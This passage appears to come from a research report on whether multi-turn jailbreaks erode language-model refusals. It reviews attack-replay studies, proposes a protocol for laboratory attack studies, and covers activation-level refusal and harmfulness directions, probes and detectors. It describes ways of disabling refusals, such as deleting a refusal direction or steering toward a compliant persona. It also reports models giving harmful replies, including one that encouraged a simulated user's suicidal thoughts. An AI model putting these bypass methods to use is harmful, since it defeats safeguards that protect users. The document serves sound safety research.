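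*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study changes in how models present themselves. In a new chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long programming session it might name a favorite language. The researchers collected 57 real sessions and asked the same fixed questions on side branches of these sessions and after filler of matching length and structure. The judge didn't know which answer came from which condition.

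In one session with 1,242 user turns, answers were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they resembled a standard assistant's. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the filler. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, so the effect didn't depend on what had happened in that session. Across all 57 sessions, the gap between answers in the session and answers in a new chat was already present at the earliest checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Without these two checks, the gap at the end of a session would have looked like gradual wear.

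The results also depended on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points across the sessions, but the five judges that Ding and colleagues compared disagreed even on the gap's direction. These results don't concern refusals of harmful requests. An attack study would have to use harmful requests as its test questions, with at least two at each side branch. One should be a plain version of the attacker's goal, to detect erosion specific to that goal, and another should be an unrelated request, to detect a general weakening.

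### Feedback from somebody else's conversation

An attacker with feedback can learn more than one without it, but it also reads more text and sees examples of how the target writes. A yoked control removes these other differences by giving a second attacker the same amount of feedback from a conversation it didn't take part in.

The design comes from research on animal learning. One animal can end or avoid something unpleasant by its own behavior, while a partner gets the same events at the same times whatever it does. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) describes an experiment, published by Moore and Gormezano in 1961, in which people could avoid a puff of air by closing an eyelid in time. Each person's partner got a puff on the same trials, whether or not they blinked. The people who could avoid the puff learned to blink more often, apparently because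 blinking prevented it.

In 1964 Church argued that such comparisons are biased. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, explains the argument with an example in which half the animals are sensitive to electric shocks and half are not. When the animals can end the shocks, the sensitive ones do so quickly and the insensitive ones let them run on. Long shocks harm only the sensitive animals.

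No animal with control is then harmed, because the sensitive ones always cut the shocks short. But in a quarter of the pairs, a sensitive partner depends on an insensitive controller and gets long shocks. The yoked group does worse overall, even though lacking control did no harm in itself. Church also pointed out that an animal's sensitivity changes from moment to moment. Only the animal with control can end a shock sooner when it hurts more.

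Later experiments gave conflicting results about how much this matters. Cormier tested the argument in experiments on 228 rabbits, using animals matched before pairing, several partners for one controller, and animals yoked to themselves. The results supported Church, and Cormier attributed the difference between the groups to bias.

Job gave each controlling chick two yoked partners. In a later test, the yoked chicks failed to escape on 53% of trials, compared with 21% for the controllers and 3% for chicks that had received no earlier shocks. If the pattern of shocks explained this, the two partners of one controller should have performed alike, but their escape times were essentially uncorrelated (0.02). Job concluded that differences between animals didn't explain the result, but did not test Church's point about moment-to-moment changes.

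Using language models as attackers avoids part of Church's problem, because two copies of the same model are equally capable at the start. The closest procedure with animals is to yoke an animal to its own record. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* describes an experiment with eight mice in which researchers recorded when each mouse got shocks at one lever, then replayed that schedule to the same mouse at another lever. Harmful goals still differ in difficulty, so each yoked attacker should pursue the same goal against the same target as its partner.

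But matching the goals creates another problem, because feedback from another conversation can still be useful. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of educational games, notes that a yoked learner may get the help they need by chance. Similarly, a refusal sent to one attacker may reveal what leads the target to refuse any request for that goal. The yoked attacker then learns something too, so the comparison understates the value of learning.

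The yoked comparison could also overstate how much the attacker learns. A yoked language model may notice that a reply doesn't fit what it wrote, become confused and send worse messages than it would have sent with no feedback. Researchers can check for this by adding an attacker that gets no feedback and seeing whether the yoked one does worse. They could also pass on only a numerical score for each reply, which would be less likely to look out of place.

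### How much of a successful attack does the target need to read?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, came closest to running these tests on real attacks. They took recorded conversations, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. In their largest test the target was Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4o scored its replies from 1 to 5, with 5 counting as a success.

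If the original attack reached score $v_j$ at turn $j$, and sending only the last $k$ messages reaches $\tilde v_{j,k}$, the effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that does about as well:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k:\tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that the researchers tolerate. For a five-turn attack, the ratio $H_{\text{eff}}/j$ is 1 if all five messages were necessary and 0.2 if the last one was enough. If no length reaches the required score, the horizon is undefined.

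Starting from 1,500 harmful goals, Wei and colleagues obtained 111 successful five-turn conversations. On average, about the last two and a half of the five messages were enough for the attack to succeed, a ratio of 0.512. In one conversation, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5, which gives a ratio of 0.4. In a smaller set of two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73, which implies that the last message alone was enough in about 54% of them.

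Wei and colleagues distinguish the turns an attacker needs to find a message from the turns the target needs to read for that message to work. The attacker may have learned from the early turns what to ask later, even if the target didn't need to read them. In the crossed experiment's terms, a shortened replay keeps what the attacker learned and removes part of the context. If the ratio is right, many of these attacks didn't depend on wearing the target down over the whole conversation, although they often needed some recent context.

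The ratio is less informative than it looks because the researchers tried several lengths and took the shortest that worked. Suppose the number of messages made no difference and every replay had a 20% chance of matching the original score. The last message alone would then work for 20% of conversations, two messages would be the shortest working length for another 16%, and so on. Among conversations with a defined horizon, the average ratio would be 0.513, almost exactly the published figure.

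If every replay had an 80% chance of success instead, the average ratio would be 0.25. History is irrelevant in both cases, so the ratios differ only because the success rates do. We therefore can't infer from the ratio alone how much history the attacks needed. Counting the undefined horizons would help, because about a third of conversations would have no working length at 20% per replay, and almost none would at 80%.

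The choice of conversations adds to the problem, because all 111 had succeeded once, some perhaps by luck, and even the full five messages might fail the next time. A short replay that fails by bad luck makes the horizon look longer than it is, and each extra length tested adds another chance of a lucky success. Repeated replays, which Wei and colleagues mention as future work, would deal with both problems. With 20 replays at every length, researchers could plot the success rate against the number of messages and see whether more history helps.

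Measuring what the early turns taught the attacker would also require a new attacker that pursues the same goals with only two or three turns. In a separate test on failed attacks, attackers that continued with a shortened history often did better than those that kept all of it, so keeping the full history sometimes helped the target.

### Luck and learning outside AI

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines a related question: whether people and organizations that succeed after repeated failures have learned something or have just kept trying. The data cover 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-ups with venture capital, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organizations.

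If only chance mattered, the quality of attempts would stay the same throughout a run of failures. The researchers therefore compared the first attempt with the second-to-last, leaving out the last because it succeeded. They measured quality by reviewers' scores for the grants, the size of the investment for the start-ups and the number of people wounded for the attacks. The later attempts scored higher in all three fields, although the evidence for start-ups was weak (p = 0.06).

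Steady learning should also make long runs of failure rarer than they would be by chance, but in all three fields they were more common than chance. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many components, and people either reuse the best version of a component from their last $k$ attempts or make a new one. With $k=0$, every attempt is a fresh draw. Below a critical value of $k$, good versions get lost and quality soon stops improving, while above it quality keeps rising.

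The model predicts that people who start out alike can have very different outcomes. In the data, those who eventually succeeded and those who didn't had similar first results, but by the second failure the groups already differed in how quickly they tried again. Only the successful group went on to shorten the time between attempts.

A mixture of easy and hard cases could also produce long runs of failure, as the second section showed for harmful requests. Similar first results make this explanation less likely but don't exclude it, because one noisy result is weak evidence of a person's underlying chance of success. There is also no equivalent of a reset target, so scores could rise because grant reviewers became more lenient towards persistent applicants, not because the applications improved. However, Yin and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the grant analysis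 without revised applications.

An attack study can do better by resending the first and second-to-last messages of each attack many times, each time with an empty context. If the later message succeeds more often, the attacker has found a better message, and erosion can't be the reason. Researchers should also run this test on the fixed attacker's messages, which might happen to get stronger towards the end of the list.

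### A protocol for a laboratory

A laboratory could combine these tests in one study.

1. Write each harmful goal as a request that makes sense alone. Have one attacking model write ten messages for each goal before seeing any reply, and use them in both fixed conditions. For the learning attacker, use the same model with the same instructions plus the target's replies.
2. Run the four conditions with ten replies each, and don't stop at a success. In a separate baseline, send the plain request ten times in new conversations.
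3. After the first, fifth and tenth replies in the conditions with context, ask the two test questions on side branches, and ask them again after filler of the same length.
4. Pick conversations at random, including failures, and replay each one 20 times with new replies and 20 times with the recorded ones. Swap the final messages of the fixed and learning attackers.
5. Add a yoked attacker for each learning attacker, matched by goal and target.
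6. Give the final judge only the goal and the reply, without the condition or turn number. Use a different judge for any scores that guide the attacker, and have people check samples from early and late turns in every condition.

The baseline in step 2 separates chance from variety in the attacker's messages. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control in a study of models' confidence. In one condition, each conversation continued with four neutral follow-ups. In the other, models answered the same question five times in separate conversations. Only variation beyond that found in the separate conversations counted as drift.

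The number of goals depends mostly on whether the laboratory wants to measure the interaction. For each goal, let $Y$ be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, with subscripts for the attacker (fixed or learning) and the context (kept or emptied). The interaction is the average of

$$D = Y_{L,\text{kept}}-Y_{F,\text{kept}}-Y_{L,\text{emptied}}+Y_{F,\text{emptied}}$$

To detect an average of size $\delta$ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about

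$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

goals, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $D$. If the four outcomes are independent, $\sigma^2$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the four success rates. With the invented rates this is 0.09 + 0.1875 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.7275, and $\delta$ is 0.15, so $n$ is 254. The same formula works for comparing two conditions, with only their two variances in the sum.

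| Comparison | Success rates | Goals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, with context kept | 25% and 60% | 28 |
| Context, with the learning attacker | 30% and 60% | 40 |
| Learning, with context emptied | 10% and 30% | 59 |
| Context, with the fixed attacker | 10% and 25% | 97 |
| Interaction | all four | 254 |

A study with 50 goals could therefore detect that context helps a learning attacker, but it would probably miss the effect on a fixed attacker and have little chance of detecting the interaction. If the interaction were half as large, the laboratory would need about 1,000 goals. It might need somewhat fewer, because easy goals tend to succeed in every condition, which makes $D$ vary less.

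Repeating the experiment on the same goals is less efficient than adding new ones. If $m$ repetitions on one goal give values of $D$ with correlation $\rho$, the total number of repetitions must grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five repetitions per goal and a correlation of 0.1, the laboratory would need 356 repetitions, which requires 72 goals.

Judge errors also raise the number of goals needed. If the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks and wrongly reports success for 2% of failed ones, the measured interaction shrinks from 15 to 13.2 points, and the laboratory needs 329 goals instead of 254. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in all four conditions. If they differ, adding goals can't correct the problem.

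With 254 goals, the four main conditions require 10,160 replies from the target. Anthropic's adaptive coding test of Claude Opus 5 was nearly as large.

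## Do the model's internal states show erosion?

The experiments in the last section compare a model's inputs with its outputs. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the steps in between. The model passes each token through a few dozen layers, and each layer produces several thousand numbers for that token, called activations. If a long conversation weakens a refusal, the activations should differ before the model starts its reply.

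### Reading a signal

Researchers usually start with two sets of requests, such as harmful and harmless ones, and average the activations for each set at one layer and one token. The difference between the averages is a direction:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

To read the signal for a new request, they project its activations $h$ onto this direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

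In an invented model with only two activations per token, harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). Only the first number differs, so the direction runs along the first axis. A new request at (3, 9) scores 3, halfway between the two groups, because the second number does not affect the score.

A direction in a model's activations can control behavior as well as track it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that deleting one direction largely disabled chat models' refusals of 100 harmful instructions, while adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal.

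A test for erosion compares the signal for the same message $q$ after a history $H$ and without one:

$$\Delta s = s(q,H) - s(q,\varnothing)$$

A negative $\Delta s$ would suggest erosion if neutral text of the same length didn't lower the signal as much. What has eroded depends on what the direction measures.

### Weaker refusal or a harmless-looking request?

A model may comply because its tendency to refuse has weakened, or because the conversation has made the request look harmless. Both are erosion by this report's definition if the message is the same. But if the attacker sends milder messages, the model may be judging each one correctly.

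*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their activations. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered by whether the model refused.

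To test this, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instructions could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally didn't, although the same push made the model refuse harmless instructions without the added question.

A model can therefore detect that a prompt is harmful and still answer it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation they spend on each token, 62 of 200 harmful prompts already produced a positive danger signal at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer. *HARC* (2026) compares three single-message attacks. One lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, another lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal rose, and the third lowered both.

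### The same text after a longer history

In their many-shot study, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to the test for erosion. They placed a fixed harmful question after 1 to 16 harmful examples, recorded the activations at the final token, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map fitted to harmful and harmless questions asked alone. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations started among those of the harmful questions and moved progressively as examples were added, reaching the harmless side by 16 examples.

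The question never changed, so milder wording can't explain the movement. But the comparison had no harmless examples of the same length, so either content or length could have caused it. The comparison also can't show whether harmfulness or refusal had changed, because the models presumably refused the harmful questions used to fit the map.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem in *ALTSTEER* by using only harmful requests to find their refusal direction. They subtracted the average activations for requests the model answered from those for requests it refused. For each new request, they measured how closely the activations matched this direction, averaged the results over all layers, and took a score above zero as a sign that the model was leaning towards refusal. Their main tests used single requests, but tracking this score as harmful examples accumulate would show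 more directly whether refusal had weakened.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined five successful attacks they had carried out by hand. The targets were Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, extra training meant to disrupt harmful replies by changing the activations that produce them.

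The researchers kept the wording of the final harmful reply fixed. They fed it back to the model after the last user message alone, then with one earlier exchange included, and so on up to the whole conversation. A small classifier called a probe used the model's activations to label each token of the reply as harmful or benign. They had trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single exchanges. The probes correctly labelled 99.7% of test tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the other.

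As the context grew, the probes generally labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added exchange. After the full conversation, the probes rated the reply as more benign than harmful.

The reply can't have become milder, but the large first step is hard to interpret because a last message that refers back to earlier ones makes little sense alone. The probes also measured how the model represented a reply it had already given, so they don't show whether its refusal signal had fallen beforehand. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the probes may respond to another difference between their training data and these conversations. The high test scores don't rule this out, because the test tokens, like the training data, came from single exchanges.

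Pasting the whole history into one user message gave nearly identical results. It made almost no difference here who appeared to have written the earlier text, although speaker markers had mattered a great deal in Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot tests. When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from its final reply, the share of harmful labels rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. Replacing the history with a blunt version of the request consistently raised that share.

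The weakness made circuit breakers less effective against multi-turn attacks. They had reduced the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8% in earlier research, but 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks still succeeded, compared with 64.2% against the original model.

### Can harm become easier to detect while refusals weaken?

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They ran three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with up to ten turns per attempt. To find directions in the models' internal states that separate harmful goals from harmless ones, they used 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. They then tested the directions on 50 new harmful goals and 50 new harmless ones.

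The researchers measured the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC rose from early to late turns, although they plot the values without listing them. It was generally highest when the model read the full conversation, and lower when it read only the latest message or the conversation pasted into one message.

The messages change from turn to turn, and Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the rise over turns may come from later messages being more explicit. Comparing the same latest message with and without its history avoids this problem, and in that comparison the history made harm easier to detect. However, the harmful goals came with attack conversations and the harmless ones with ordinary dialogues, so the direction may partly reflect the attacker's manner.

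AUROC can also rise while the signal weakens. In an invented example, harmful requests score 2 on average at an early turn and harmless ones score 1. By a late turn, the averages have fallen to 1 and −1. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, the AUROC rises from 76% to 92%. But if the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5, the share of harmful requests it refuses falls from 69% to 31%.

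Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with their refusal direction, as we'd expect from Zhao and colleagues' results. But their refusal direction was a stand-in that they calculated from the difference between successful and failed attacks. They also only observed activations, so they can't show that a change in refusal caused the attacks to succeed.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and applied them to the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez got their best results by fitting directions to whole conversations and reading them at the user's message. Information about harm may remain in the activations but lie along a direction that a single-exchange probe doesn't measure.

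A direction can even reverse its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They replayed a conversation in which a model makes wild claims about chakras, and tested a fixed set of questions and yes-or-no answers. For questions about chakras, true and false answers swapped sides along that direction, and the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero. Answers to general science questions kept their usual pattern, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%.

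A direction for ethics also flipped when the user told the model to give the opposite answer to everything. A harmfulness score could likewise fall because its direction no longer measures what it did at the start, although these experiments did not test refusals. To check for this, researchers can branch off from each conversation history, ask a fixed set of harmful and harmless questions, and see whether the direction still separates the two.

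### A warning signal in real conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses a different signal, the gradient, which describes how each weight would have to change to make a given reply more likely. The detector pairs the user's text with the opening of a compliant reply and calculates the gradient without changing any weights. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores the text by how similar its gradient is to an average gradient from known unsafe requests.

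They compared 537 attacks written by people with 2,000 harmless conversations from real users, matched for length. The detector scored one message at a time, several neighboring messages together, or all the user's messages at once, and kept the highest score in each conversation. The table shows the AUROC, including for 149 successful automated attacks that escalated gradually.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks by people | Llama 3.1 8B, gradual attacks | Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks by people |
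|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 50% | 56% |
| Three | 76% | 31% | 57% |
| Seven | 74% | 30% | 55% |
| All | 74% | 32% | 59% |

On Llama, adding earlier messages made it harder for the detector to tell attacks from ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless text pulls the gradient away from the unsafe average. The detector read only the user's messages, joined into one text, so its decline in accuracy doesn't show that the model's refusals weakened over the conversation. The decline did not appear on Qwen, where the signal was weak at every length.

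For the gradual attacks, a score based on single messages was no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, did far worse. Its AUROC was 14%, meaning it usually rated the attack messages as less suspicious than ordinary users' messages. It read each message alone and nobody was trying to wear it down, so the messages most likely just looked mild. Sheta and colleagues point out that the unsafe content typically appeared in the target's replies, which neither detector read.

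The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more than the number of messages. When 183 artificial conversations replaced the real ones, the AUROC at three messages was 98%. The threshold chosen on that set wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations and 91% of the real ones.

### Does the model drift out of character?

Training also gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship program, measured how far models move from that character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. The assistant axis is the difference between a model's average activations as the assistant and its average activations in other roles.

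The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three targets stayed near their usual position when helping with coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

Conversation length alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, though that message depends on the earlier conversation. The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen took on a criminal role and answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to normal,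 and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

To see whether distance from the usual character led to harmful replies, the researchers asked Qwen and the other models the same 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges. Each opening assigned a role and raised an unrelated subject. The further the opening had moved the model from its usual character, the more often it gave harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15–27% of the variation. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

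Lu and colleagues also intervened. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the position along the axis $v$, here scaled to length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\,0)$$

The formula moves the position up to $\tau$ if it is below that minimum and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On 1,100 prompts that combined a role with a harmful question, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. But these were single requests, not long conversations, and the researchers chose the capping settings partly by their results on the same prompts. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65–89% of the prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26–35%.

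The evidence from long conversations consists of a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one, Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same both times, so a change in the user can't explain the difference. However, capping applied from the first turn, so the model's earlier replies also changed. We can't tell whether capping only the last reply, after the original history, would have prevented the harmful response.

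### Changing the signal itself

Changing a model's persona can stop it from refusing without erasing the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a "compliant persona" direction to the activations of two small models as they answered 313 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of its replies counted as successful bypasses, and most of the rest were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

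The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so it wasn't simply the refusal direction reversed. It was also nearly at right angles to the assistant axis, so this result doesn't explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

Zhong and Li added the persona direction at layer 20 of Llama. Removing it at the same layer returned the refusal rate to 96.8%, but this largely undid their own change. Removing it at layer 18, before the addition, had no effect. Removal at layer 22 is a more informative test because the persona had already passed through the intervening layers. It brought the refusal rate back to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%, so refusal could still recover at that point.

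Zhong and Li imposed the compliant state on single requests. To test whether a long conversation produces a similar state, researchers would need a self-contained request that the model refuses when it is sent alone but answers after a particular history. They could record the harmfulness and refusal signals in both cases, then restore each signal in turn to its level without the history, changing only the activations for the final request. If the harmfulness signal had held steady and restoring the refusal signal brought the refusal back, weakened refusal would be the better explanation. If restoring the harmfulness signal brought the refusal back instead, the history had probably made the request look harmless.

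Even this test needs controls, because a strong enough push along the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything. Researchers would have to show that the restored model still answers harmless requests after the same history, and that pushing the model by the same amount along a random direction has no effect. They would also have to check that each direction still does what it did in an empty context, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.
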